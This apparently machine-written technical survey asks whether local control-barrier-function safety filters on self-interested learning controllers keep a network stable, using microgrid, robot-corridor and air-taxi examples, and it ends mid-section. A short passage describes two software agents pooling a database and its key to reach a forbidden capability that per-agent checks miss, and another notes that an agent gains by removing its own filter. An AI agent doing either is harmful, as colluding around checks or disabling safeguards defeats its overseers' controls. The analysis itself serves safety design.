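# Do Local Safety Constraints on Self-Interested Learning Agents Guarantee Global Stability?

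## What is constrained, and what "stable" can mean

Multi-agent control means running one physical network with several controllers, each in charge of its own part. Engineers use or propose it for microgrids (small electricity networks with their own generators), road traffic, water pipes and chemical plants, where a central controller would have to gather a lot of data and compute every action itself. When nobody knows the network's equations well, each controller can learn its job by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Controllers make mistakes while they learn, and some mistakes burn out equipment. A common proposal is therefore to give each controller a local safety constraint, a rule on its own states or actions that it enforces with information it has or gets from its neighbours. Proponents expect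 these local constraints to keep the whole network stable.

Whether it does depends on what the rule covers, and on the word "stable", which control theorists and game theorists use for different things.

### The agents and their rewards

Kosaraju, Sivaranjani and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Distributed Control of Dissipative Networked Systems*, set out a model that fits most such networks. (A dissipative system stores no more energy, in a generalised sense, than its surroundings supply.) At time step t, agent i has a state x_i, takes an action u_i, and receives a coupling input ν_i that depends on its neighbours. Together these fix its next state:

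x_i(t+1) = f_i( x_i(t), u_i(t), ν_i(t) )

Each agent tries to maximise its own expected sum of discounted rewards,

J_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

where r_i depends only on agent i's state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away weighs about 35% as much as one received now.

Their example is a direct-current microgrid of four generating units connected in a ring by four transmission lines. A unit's state is its current and voltage, its action is the setting of a power converter, and its coupling input is the net current arriving over its two lines. The current in a line responds to the voltage difference between its ends, so a unit that raises its own voltage shifts its neighbours' voltages a moment later. The reward, −k(V − V*)², penalises the squared distance between the unit's own voltage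 V and its target V*, and does not include the neighbours' voltages.

### How a learner changes, and why its world shifts

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for each state, a probability for each action. One of the simplest ways to improve a policy, which Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes along with its many refinements, is to run it, add up the discounted rewards G that followed each action, and adjust the policy's parameters θ:

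θ ← θ + η γ^t (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, η is a small step size and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the agent's expected return from that state. The update makes an action more probable if its return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. The formula has no term for the other agents, so an independent learner of this kind treats them as part of its environment.

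That is harmless for a lone learner in a fixed environment. Q-learning, a related method that estimates the value of each action in each state, provably converges to the right values as long as the agent keeps trying every action and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate. With several learners the proof no longer applies, because each agent's environment includes other agents that are also changing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) calls this a "moving-target" problem, because the best policy for one agent changes whenever the others change theirs. In the microgrid, the same converter setting at the same voltage can have a different result next week because the neighbours have learned to push more current down the line. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's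 expected return can fall even while its own policy stays the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports that the effect grows stronger the less the agents know of each other's policies. Exploration adds to the problem, since one agent's experiments look like noise to the others.

### Barriers, filters and a worked example

The local constraint that recurs most in this literature is the control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard account. Take a system whose state x moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and choose a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe states. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state, some permitted action u satisfies

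dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. In practice it is often just a positive constant times h, the choice in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). Well inside the safe set h is large, and the condition permits it to fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge itself, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets this condition makes the safe set forward invariant: a state that starts in the set never leaves it. (The theorem also needs the gradient of h to be non-zero on the edge.) To impose the condition on a controller that somebody else designed, or that a program learned, engineers add a safety filter. At each moment the filter takes the proposed action u_prop and solves

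minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve very fast. A proposal that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

In a simplified example, a generating unit's only state is its voltage V, and the action u sets the rate of change directly, dV/dt = u, in volts per second. The equipment tolerates at most 50 volts, so h = 50 − V. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes −u + 2(50 − V) ≥ 0, or u ≤ 2(50 − V). At 48 volts the limit on u is 4, so the filter leaves a proposed action of 3 unchanged but replaces 10 with 4. The limit falls to 2 at 49 volts and to zero at 50. If the learner starts at 48 volts and always proposes 10, the filtered voltage is V(t) = 50 − 2e^(−2t), which reaches 49.73 volts after one second and 49.96 after two, but never reaches 50.

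Connecting a neighbour changes the dynamics to dV/dt = u + ν. The limit becomes u ≤ 2(50 − V) − ν, so the filter requires the value of ν, or at least a bound on it. Suppose the neighbour's current is pushing the voltage up at 8 volts per second when V = 49. The filter then requires u ≤ −6. If the lowest u the converter can produce is −5, no permitted action satisfies the condition, and the voltage passes 50 a third of a second later if nothing changes. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, treat this conflict between safety conditions and actuator limits as a known weakness of the method, and derive tests for when the program has a solution. The theorem still holds, because a function h is not a control barrier function for a system where no permitted action satisfies its condition, but checking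 whether h qualifies requires taking the neighbours into account.

Many safe reinforcement learning methods use a less strict constraint, which only keeps the expected total of some cost below a limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, warn that this is weaker than safety at every moment. A policy that exceeds 50 volts in one run out of a hundred can still satisfy a limit on the average.

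### Three properties under one name

**Joint safety** means that the whole network's state stays within its safe set. In the microgrid, this means that all four voltages remain between 46 and 50 volts at all times.

**State stability** concerns what happens after a disturbance. A network is Lyapunov stable at its operating point if, for any tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that a state starting within δ of the point stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if the state also returns to the point. For example, when someone switches on a large heater in an asymptotically stable network, the voltages might dip from 48 to 47.6, swing a little and return to 48. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a generalised height above the operating point that never increases as the state moves.

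**Learning stability** means that the agents' policies settle, or at least stay within a known region, while all the agents are learning. Suppose commuters try each day to improve on yesterday's route. Their learning is stable if everyone has stopped switching after some weeks, and unstable if the crowd switches from one road to the other every morning. Buşoniu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean convergence to a policy that no longer changes. Some theorems rule out such convergence for whole classes of learning rules.

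Ames and colleagues distinguish the first two using the notion of safety that Leslie Lamport introduced in computer science in 1977, which requires that bad things do not happen. Returning to an operating point is the other kind of property, which requires that good things eventually happen. The word "stable" can mislead here, because their theorem also makes the safe set itself asymptotically stable, so that a state knocked outside the set returns to it. This is useful protection against noise, but it does not guarantee where in the set the state ends up.

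### Having one without the others

A voltage that swings between 47 and 49 volts forever is safe but never settles. A safety filter can cause this kind of behaviour even though it interferes as little as possible with a controller that worked before. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a filter to a system that returns to the origin from any starting point, and find that some motions then circle forever.

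Their example has three dimensions and a forbidden ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the first coordinate of the state decays at rate 1 and the other two spiral inwards at rate 6, so every path ends at the origin. With the filter, a state that starts at (2.4, 0, 0.917), on the side of the ball's surface away from the origin, travels round a circle of radius 0.917 and returns to its starting point every 6.3 time units. Working through the same equations shows that a state on the surface slightly nearer the origin goes round the ball and reaches the origin, while one slightly further out slides to (3, 0, 0), directly behind the ball, and stops there. All three paths satisfy the safety constraint. Stopping at (3, 0, 0) is more worrying in practice than circling, because neighbouring states end up there too.

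Tuning α can prevent some of this behavior. Mestres and colleagues prove that, in two dimensions and under mild conditions, a steep enough linear α rules out endless circling. Unwanted resting points on the edge of the safe set are harder to remove because their position does not depend on α. In some cases no tuning helps. They show that for any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, there is an unbounded safe set in which the state, from certain starting points, grows without bound under every controller that keeps it in the set.

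Agents' policies can settle without the state settling. For example, suppose one learner chooses u in the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with a cost of x² + 10u² per step. If the learner does nothing, the state grows by 20% a step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the best possible policy is u = −0.144x, which gives a discounted cost of 2.73 from x = 1, against 3.57 for doing nothing. A learner that finds this policy has no reason to change it, but the state still grows by 5.6% a step and x is above 15 after fifty steps. This growth adds little to the discounted cost because the cost per step rises by only about 11% while the discount halves its weight. More generally, with a small enough γ, even a controller that does nothing counts as stabilising for the discounted problem, whatever the real system does (*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation*, 2025).

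De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) note in *Discounted LQR* that for linear systems with quadratic costs, under standard conditions, the best policy always stabilises the state once γ is close enough to 1. In the example above, γ = 0.9 suffices. But how close γ must be depends on the system, and raising it can sometimes destabilise the state. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the best policy is stabilising for γ below 0.02, destabilising from 0.02 to 0.12, and stabilising again above that. Designers who know the system's equations can check whether their choice of γ gives a stabilising policy, but this is harder for those who chose reinforcement learning because they didn't know the equations.

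A single agent whose filter always has a solution stays safe even if its policy never stops changing, because the filter acts on whatever action the policy proposes. A system can also be stable but unsafe, as when a voltage returns to 48 V after every disturbance but overshoots to 51 V, outside the safe range, on the way.

### What self-interest adds

Amato covers the cooperative case, in which all agents receive one joint reward. A designer can include the stability of the whole network in that reward, so that every agent is rewarded for maintaining it. Self-interested learners have separate rewards, which does not imply malice. In the microgrid, for example, each unit loses reward when its own voltage strays but not when its corrections disturb a neighbouring unit, and no unit is rewarded for the stability of the network. Kosaraju and colleagues warn that the combined actions of such controllers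 may destabilise the whole system.

When agents have separate rewards, it is also less clear what counts as successful learning, because each agent's return depends on the others' policies. The usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, though it may require agents to randomise.

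Suppose two neighbouring units can each correct their voltage gently or hard. If both are gentle, each receives a reward of 3. If one is hard and the other gentle, the hard one receives 4 and the gentle one 1. If both are hard, their corrections work against each other over the line, making the voltages swing, and each receives 2. Correcting hard brings a higher reward whatever the neighbour does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to correct hard. Learners that reach it have achieved learning stability, even though both would receive more, and the voltages would be steadier, if both corrected gently. Buşoniu and colleagues raise a related doubt, that the link between reaching such equilibria state by state and performing well over time is unclear.

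So the question of whether local constraints on self-interested learners guarantee global stability has three versions, and an answer to one need not carry over to the next:

- If every agent obeys its own safety constraint, does the state of the whole network stay within the safe set?
- If every agent obeys its own safety constraint, does the network stay near its operating point, or return to it, after a small disturbance?
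- If every agent obeys its own safety constraint while all of them keep learning, do their policies settle, or at least stay within a known region?

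## Counterexamples: every agent obeys its constraint and the network still fails

A two-agent network is enough to give a counterexample to the second question. It also shows a problem with the first. If the safe set is only the combination of the agents' own limits, agents that obey those limits keep the network safe by definition, but they may not be able to continue obeying them.

### Two agents, each stable alone

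The states of the two agents change as follows:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁ + u₂

Each agent must keep its own state between −1 and 1. Its reward is −u², where u is the effort it proposes, so its best policy is to propose u = 0 whatever the other agent does. Once both agents have learned this policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, so this network has learning stability.

Each agent is stable when its neighbour's state is held at zero, because dx/dt = −x shrinks any disturbance. When the agents are connected and both states equal x, each agent loses x through its own decay but gains 2x from its neighbour, so both states grow. The network's eigenvalues, or growth rates, are +1 for equal states and −3 for opposite states. A disturbance that pushes both states the same way therefore grows by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time.

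Each agent now has a safety filter with α(h) = h. For agent 1's upper limit, h = 1 − x₁, so the barrier condition allows x₁ to rise no faster than 1 − x₁. Substituting the dynamics gives u₁ ≤ 1 − 2x₂, and the lower limit similarly gives u₁ ≥ −1 − 2x₂. The limits on u₂ are the same with x₁ in place of x₂. When x₂ = 0, agent 1's filter permits any effort between −1 and 1, so a designer who tested the agents one at a time would find that both were stable and neither filter intervened.

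Suppose the network starts at (0.1, 0.1) and the actuators can supply any effort. Until the states reach 0.5, the filters do nothing and both states grow as 0.1e^t. Above 0.5, the filters limit the growth rate to 1 − x, so the network approaches the corner (1, 1) without reaching it. It is safe but not stable, because it never returns to the origin. At the corner, each agent's neighbour pushes its state up at a rate of 2 and its own decay pulls it down at a rate of 1, so its filter must supply an effort of −1 indefinitely to balance them. If the network starts at (−0.1, −0.1), it approaches the opposite corner. Near the origin, only starting points where x₁ is exactly −x₂ lead back to it.

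Real actuators have limits. If each agent's effort must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, a permitted action can satisfy the filter's barrier condition only while 1 − 2x ≥ −0.5, or x ≤ 0.75. Beyond that point, the states leave the box even if both agents brake as hard as they can.

| Time | Both states, unlimited effort | Both states, effort limited to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.6 | 0.50 (filters start to act) | 0.50 (filters start to act) |
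| 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 (filters become infeasible) |
| 3.0 | 0.88 | 1.00 (states leave the box) |
| 4.0 | 0.95 | 1.86 |

Failure became unavoidable well before x = 0.75. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the states grows at a rate of x₁ + x₂ + u₁ + u₂. The efforts can subtract at most 1, so once the sum exceeds 1, the agents cannot stop it rising. On this path that happens at x = 0.5, just as the filters start to act. With a gentler barrier condition, α(h) = ah, the filters start earlier, at x = a/(1 + a), but the states still creep upwards and pass 0.5 for every positive a. The box that each agent guards is larger than the set that the two can defend together, and neither agent can find this out from its own equation and limits.

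The example depends on strong coupling and on a reward that doesn't penalise an agent's own state. If the coupling were less than 1 instead of 2, the network would be stable without any control, which is the idea behind small-gain conditions. Small disturbances would also return to zero if the agents proposed u = −kx with k above 1, and they could learn to do so if the reward penalised each agent's own state.

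### How a filter can strand a good controller

A better proposal does not always solve the problem. In the example of the forbidden ball, the filter left some states circling or stuck that the controller alone would have brought back to the origin. Mestres and colleagues also give an exact condition for a state to get stuck. Let f̃(x) be the motion that the unfiltered controller would produce. A state x* that the unfiltered controller would leave becomes a resting point of the filtered system if and only if

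h(x*) = 0 and f̃(x*) = δ g(x*) G(x*)⁻¹ g(x*)ᵀ ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

Here g describes how actions enter the dynamics, G contains the weights that the filter puts on changing each action, and ∇h is the gradient of the barrier function, which points into the safe set. If the action sets the velocity directly and all the weights are equal, the second equation reduces to f̃(x*) = δ∇h(x*). This means that the state is on the edge of the safe set and the controller is pushing it straight out. The filter removes the outward push, and there is no sideways motion, so the state stays where it is.

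In one of their examples, the safe set is a disc of radius 3.16 centred at (0, 2), and the controller proposes a velocity of (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂). At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, the proposed velocity is (9, 3) and the gradient is (−6, −2), so the condition holds with δ = −1.5. Without the filter, a state at (3, 3) would move out to about x₁ = 5.7 and then converge to the origin. With the filter, it stays at (3, 3), and states that start nearby end up there too. This happens even though the disc is convex and contains no obstacle, because the controller's unfiltered path from (3, 3) to the origin leaves the disc.

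Obstacles make such points harder to avoid. For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues show that a bounded forbidden region creates at least one unwanted resting point unless the state circles for ever. Often the only such point is a saddle, which almost every path avoids. They also construct a hooked obstacle and a linear system for which every stabilising linear controller leaves a stable unwanted resting point, so only a nonlinear controller could avoid it.

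Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, had already found the problem in a related design. Their controller solves a single quadratic program rather than correcting a separate proposal. Safety is a hard constraint, and decreasing a Lyapunov function V is a soft one that can be violated with a penalty. They take V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). A state that comes down from above stops on top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), where V is 10.1. Half a radian round the obstacle in either direction, V is 10.9, so moving along the edge doesn't reduce it. In general, such a point is stable if V curves upwards along the edge more sharply than the obstacle falls away. That holds here because V weights x₁² six times as heavily as x₂². If the ratio were below three,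 the state would slide round the obstacle and reach the origin.

Reis and colleagues remove these points by rotating V whenever the state nears the edge in a direction that would trap it. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) point out in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that this method assumes its enlarged program always has a solution. Their own modification doesn't need this assumption, but it removes only the unwanted resting points inside the safe set and one type on the edge. A cleaner remedy is to choose the safe set to suit the controller. Mestres and colleagues prove that there are no unwanted resting points if the safe set consists of the states where a Lyapunov function of the controller is below some level. The filter then never acts, because the controller never pushes the state outwards. The designer must know such a function,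 which is difficult when the controller is a policy that is still learning.

A safety rule can force a system's state to run away. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, whose motor sets its acceleration, and the rule v ≥ p − 1. A cart standing still at p = 0 satisfies the rule. But a cart at p = 2 must move forward at a speed of at least 1, which takes it to positions where it must go even faster, so p grows at least as fast as 1 + e^t. No controller can obey the rule and bring the cart back. This rule is artificial, but it meets the general condition for runaway that Mestres and colleagues derive. They also show that if the boundary of the safe set is bounded, a steep enough linear α prevents runaway from any chosen bounded region of starting states.

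### Deadlock

When the obstacles are other robots, the unwanted resting points become deadlocks, in which robots stop before reaching their goals. In *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation*, Zinage, Jha and colleagues (2024) work out when this happens if a robot's filter has one linear constraint for each neighbour. The filtered action equals the proposed action minus a weighted sum of the directions in which the active constraints limit it. The robot deadlocks when that sum equals the proposed action, because the filtered action is then zero.

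The simplest case is a corridor with two robots that want to swap ends. Each sets its own velocity, up to a speed of 1, and they must stay at least 1 metre apart. If s is the gap between them, the barrier function is h = s² − 1. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to share responsibility for avoiding collisions. Each robot gets a weight between 0 and 1, the two weights add up to 1, and each robot may cause only its share of the permitted rate of decrease in h. If the weights are equal and h may fall at a rate of at most α(h) = h, each robot may approach at a speed of at most (s² − 1)/(4s). That is 0.375 at a gap of 2 metres and 0.048 at a gap of 1.1 metres. The gap shrinks towards 1 metre and the robots never swap ends, although neither breaks its constraint.

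In an open field, robots that are even slightly out of line would escape this deadlock. Part of each proposed velocity would point sideways, the filters would leave that part unchanged, and the robots would slide round each other. In the corridor, the walls prevent this. Small random nudges are a common remedy, but Zhang and colleagues note that they are not guaranteed to prevent the deadlock or stop it from recurring. They also note that one earlier method, based on an analysis of the forces in a deadlock, has theoretical support for only up to three robots. Their own controller estimates how likely a deadlock is from the distances and closing speeds of a robot's neighbours, and temporarily rotates the robot's goal as the risk rises. Zinage and colleagues borrow the idea of momentum from neural network training, so that a robot's recent movement carries it through a point where its filtered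 action would be zero. They claim only to minimise deadlocks, not to eliminate them.

Whether a deadlock is much less serious than a collision depends on the system, since a warehouse robot can wait for help but an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

### Constraints that conflict

Reis and Aguiar (2024) state in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that programs with barrier conditions are sure to have a solution if the actuators have no limits and either there is only one barrier function or the system has no drift. A system without drift stays where it is when the action is zero. Zero action then satisfies every barrier condition at once, because a robot that stays still does not move closer to anything. Barriers can therefore conflict only if the actuators have limits, or if the system has drift and at least two barriers.

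Air taxis in cruising flight have all of these. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) models an aircraft that must fly at 60 knots or more and can turn by at most 0.1 radians per second. At its normal speed of 110 knots, its tightest turn has a radius of about 570 metres. For each pair of aircraft, Choi and colleagues compute the largest possible safe set, which contains every relative position, heading and pair of speeds from which the two can still avoid coming too close. They build the barrier function from that computation, so no other pairwise filter could be better than theirs.

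The example then adds a third aircraft near the first two. Aircraft 1 flies due east at 110 knots. Aircraft 2 is 1.3 kilometres ahead of it and slightly to the north, heading south-west at the same speed. Aircraft 3 is the same distance ahead but to the south, flying due west at 60 knots. Every pair is inside its own safe set. The filters keep the first two aircraft apart when no third is present, but with all three, the aircraft come too close even though each is manoeuvring to avoid the others.

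An aircraft is in the safe set of a pair if some sequence of actions avoids the other aircraft. Aircraft 1 has one sequence that avoids aircraft 2 and another that avoids aircraft 3, but no sequence that avoids both. Control theorists call the states where this happens a "leaky corner", because they lie where the edges of two safe sets meet. The safe set for all three aircraft is therefore smaller than the overlap of the three pairwise sets.

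Computing the true set is possible in principle but quickly becomes impractical as aircraft are added. Describing two aircraft relative to each other takes five numbers, and Choi and colleagues computed the set for a pair within an hour on one graphics processor. Three aircraft take nine numbers, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of aircraft.

Choi and colleagues offer a sufficient condition instead. Every neighbour must be inside its pairwise safe set with aircraft 1, and at most one may be close enough to need aircraft 1's help in staying clear. The others can then avoid aircraft 1 whatever it does, so aircraft 1 only has to cooperate with the close one. But this covers only conflicts that involve aircraft 1. Two of its neighbours may still conflict with each other, and Choi and colleagues call analysing all the combinations an open problem. They train the aircraft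 to avoid crowded situations, which makes conflicts rarer but doesn't rule them out. In their simulation of eight air taxis merging into one corridor, the aircraft were still too close in 0.021% of the recorded data.

### Neighbours that do not do their share

So far every agent has run its filter faithfully, an assumption that Choi and colleagues make explicit. Their learners may propose selfish actions, but they filter those actions cooperatively. Both aircraft in a pair solve the same quadratic program to find the smallest total change to their proposed actions that satisfies the barrier condition. Each then carries out its own part of the solution.

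Suppose robot 2 in the corridor removes its filter and drives at full speed. Robot 1 still obeys its local constraint, but that constraint is only half of what kept the two apart. At a gap of 2 metres, robot 1 may advance at 0.375. At a gap of 1 metre it stands still, as its constraint requires, and robot 2 drives into it.

In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022) call an agent uncooperative if it pursues its own task without regard to the others, and adversarial if its movements always reduce the safety margin. A self-interested learner with no filter can easily be uncooperative without being adversarial.

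A worst-case filter protects against both. It requires the barrier condition to hold for the neighbour's most dangerous possible action. Robot 1 must now allow for a neighbour approaching at a speed of 1, so the limit on its own approach speed becomes (s² − 1)/(2s) − 1. At a gap of 2 metres this is −0.25, so robot 1 is already backing away. As the gap shrinks towards 1 metre, its retreat speeds up to match robot 2's advance, and they never touch, provided that the corridor behind robot 1 is long enough. A wall behind robot 1 would add a second constraint that conflicts with the first.

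This protection requires extra space. If robot 2 is parked, robot 1 could safely drive to within 1 metre of it, but the worst-case filter stops robot 1 at 2.41 metres, so it can't reach a goal any closer than that. If both robots run worst-case filters, they deadlock at 2.41 metres. Air taxis also need extra space. They must stay 2,200 feet apart, and Choi and colleagues calculate that an aircraft can be sure of keeping that distance from another, whatever the other does, only if it starts at least 4,600 feet away.

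Parwana and colleagues try to recover some of the space by adjusting the barrier condition to each neighbour's behaviour. They use α(h) = ah, where a larger a lets an agent come closer before it must slow down. Each agent keeps a separate a for every neighbour and raises or lowers it as its trust in that neighbour rises or falls. The trust score combines the margin by which the neighbour's movement satisfies the barrier condition with whether the neighbour has turned away from its direct route to make room. In the corridor, raising a from 1 to 4 would let robot 1 approach a parked neighbour to within 1.28 metres instead of 2.41. The condition still accounts for the most dangerous movement the agent thinks possible, so trust changes when the agent reacts but does not remove the protection.

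Parwana and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which three robots cross an area with one adversarial robot, which chases one of them, and two uncooperative robots. Every value of a started at 0.8. With trust-based tuning, the three robots stayed near their planned paths and reached their goals. When a stayed at 0.8, they were pushed off course and failed. A single scenario is weak evidence, and the method also relies on strong assumptions. Each agent must measure the state of every other agent perfectly and have a valid bound on how the others will move next. In the simulation, the agents assumed that no robot's velocity would change by more than 10% in a twentieth of a second. The theory also assumes unlimited actuators, but reacting late is most dangerous when actuators are limited. The researchers acknowledge that an agent surrounded by adversaries will keep raising a until it collides,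 and that a cooperative neighbour can look uncooperative when a third agent is crowding it.

| Filter | What it needs from the neighbour | Closest approach to a parked robot in the corridor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, equal shares | It runs its own filter | 1 metre | Fails if the neighbour has no filter |
| Worst-case | A known top speed | 2.41 metres | Blocks safe movements and can cause deadlock |
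| Worst-case, tuned by trust (a = 4) | A reliable bound on its next movement | 1.28 metres | Reacts later, which is risky with limited actuators |

For self-interested agents, a local safety constraint that the owner can remove is much weaker than one built into the equipment. If one robot in the corridor runs a worst-case filter, the other can gain by switching its own filter off, because the first will then back away and leave the corridor to it. If both robots reason this way, neither has any protection. Claiming a larger share of the permitted fall in h does less damage. If both robots claimed 90%, they would approach each other faster, but both limits would still reach zero at a gap of 1 metre.

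### Reaching a forbidden capability together

A 2026 proof extends the problem to agents without physical dynamics, showing that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. In the simplest case, which needs only one rule, anyone who holds both an encrypted customer database and its key can read the customers' records, which is forbidden. One software agent can obtain only the database, and another only the key. An inspector who checks what each agent can reach on its own will find no violation, but the agents can reach the records if they can pass things to each other.

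This is possible because the rule has two preconditions that must hold at once. If every capability followed from a single earlier one, the pair could reach only what one or the other could reach alone, so checking the agents separately would be enough.

The failure in the database example differs from the dynamic instability of the network with states x₁ and x₂. In that network, a disturbance grows because each agent amplifies what it receives from the other, and the failure is a matter of degree. Reducing the coupling from 2 to below 1 stabilises the network, and stronger damping can too. The database example has no disturbance, growth rate or operating point. A single exchange between the agents is enough to cause the failure, and making exchanges slower or rarer only delays it. This is closer to the case of the three aircraft, where every pair passes its check but the group does not.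 Ruling out a forbidden combination requires checking what the agents can reach jointly, or blocking the exchange altogether.

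## A proof for networks of dissipative subsystems

The agents in the counterexamples had limits on where their states could go. Kosaraju and colleagues instead limit the energy that each agent's controller may put into the network. They prove that, under this limit, a network of dissipative subsystems is stable whatever rewards the agents pursue. Their theorem is the most direct positive answer to the question about state stability, but it depends on many assumptions.

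### Supply and storage

A generating unit in their microgrid stores energy in an inductor (a coil) with inductance L that carries the current I, and in a capacitor with capacitance C at the voltage V:

S = ½LI² + ½CV²

The converter delivers energy at a rate uI, where u is now its output voltage. The lines deliver energy at a rate νV, where ν is the net current arriving over them. The unit loses RI² as heat in its resistance R, and the customer's load, with conductance G, takes GV². Adding these up gives

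dS/dt = uI + νV − RI² − GV²

The right-hand side is the supply function, and S is the storage function. Willems (1972), in *Dissipative dynamical systems part I*, gave the general theory. In discrete time, a system is dissipative with supply function w if it has a storage function S that is never negative, is zero at the operating point, and satisfies

S(x(t)) − S(x(0)) ≤ w(0) + w(1) + … + w(t−1)

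In *Dissipative Systems Theory*, van der Schaft (2017) defines a system as dissipative if it has a storage function that never rises by more than the surroundings supply, for every starting state and every permitted input. Passivity is the special case in which the supply is input times output. Unlike a Lyapunov function, which never rises, a storage function can rise, so Willems (2006) treats dissipativity as an extension of Lyapunov's idea to systems that exchange something with their surroundings.

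The units should settle at a working voltage rather than zero, so from here on I, V, u and ν stand for differences from their values at the operating point. The energy equation keeps its form because the unit's equations are linear.

### Coupling that cancels

Dissipative parts can still form an unstable network. In the symmetric two-agent network of the previous section, each agent has the storage function ½x² and the supply function νx − x², so each is dissipative. But the coupling supplies 2x₁x₂ to both agents at once, and when the states have the same sign, this energy comes from nowhere. Reversing one sign removes the problem:

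dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 2x₁

Agent 1 now receives energy at a rate 2x₁x₂ and agent 2 at a rate −2x₁x₂, so one gains exactly what the other loses. The total storage S = ½x₁² + ½x₂² changes at a rate −x₁² − x₂² = −2S. The eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, so the state circles the origin as its distance from the origin shrinks as e^(−t). If this network starts at (0.1, 0.1), it is within 0.03 of the origin at time 1.6, whereas both states of the symmetric network have reached 0.5 by then. Stronger coupling would make the state circle faster but would not slow its return to the origin.

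### How a learner breaks dissipativity

Suppose each agent can add an effort u, between −1 and 1, to its own rate of change. Agent 1's owner sells energy, so agent 1's reward is u₁x₁, the rate at which its effort adds to the stored energy. If it looks only a short way ahead, its best policy is to push its state x₁ away from zero as hard as it can, setting u₁ = 1 when x₁ is positive and u₁ = −1 when x₁ is negative.

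On its own, agent 1 would then settle at 1 or −1 instead of 0. It is also no longer dissipative towards its neighbour. If the neighbour holds ν at −0.5 while x₁ is positive, x₁ settles at 0.5 and the neighbour draws energy at a rate of 0.25 forever. Any finite store would run out, so no storage function can exist. If both agents follow this policy in the network with opposite signs, the state circles the origin forever at a distance between 1 and 1.41.

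Kosaraju and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A subsystem that is dissipative without a controller can stop being dissipative if one that adds energy is attached.

### The barrier as an energy account

Their method starts from the unit's own supply function, w_n, which includes a term for the controller. The designer then chooses a desired supply function, w_d, without that term:

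w_d = νᵀS_ν y_ν − δ‖ν‖² − ε‖y‖²

Here y collects the unit's outputs, y_ν is the output that affects its neighbours, S_ν is a fixed matrix, and δ and ε set how much energy the unit must lose. The difference w̃ = w_n − w_d is the energy the controller adds beyond what the designer wants. For the microgrid, Kosaraju and colleagues choose w_d = νV − GV² − RI², so w̃ = uI.

The barrier function is minus the sum of these differences since the start:

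b(t) = −[w̃(0) + w̃(1) + … + w̃(t−1)]

It works like a prepaid account. The balance starts at zero, rises when the controller takes energy out of the unit, and falls when the controller puts energy in. At every step the safety filter requires

w̃(t) ≤ η b(t)

where η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the balance that the controller may spend in one step. The next balance is then at least (1 − η)b(t), so the account never goes below zero. Suppose the balance is 10, η is 0.1 and the current is 2 above its operating value. The filter then allows u up to 0.5.

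In each episode of learning, the learner proposes actions. The program adds to each one the corrections that earlier episodes would have made in the same state, as a first guess at the correction needed. It then solves a quadratic program to find the smallest further change that satisfies the account's condition. By episode k, each action takes k optimisations, so Kosaraju and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the sum of the old corrections. Errors in that approximation don't affect the guarantee, because the last correction still enforces the condition. The units can use different learning algorithms.

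### Adding up the storage functions

A line with inductance L_l and resistance R_l that carries a current I_l also stores energy ½L_l I_l² and loses power R_l I_l². If it runs from unit 1 to unit 2, it takes power I_l V₁ from unit 1 and delivers I_l V₂ to unit 2. The difference, I_l(V₁ − V₂), enters the line, so the power flowing into the two units and the line through this connection adds up to zero.

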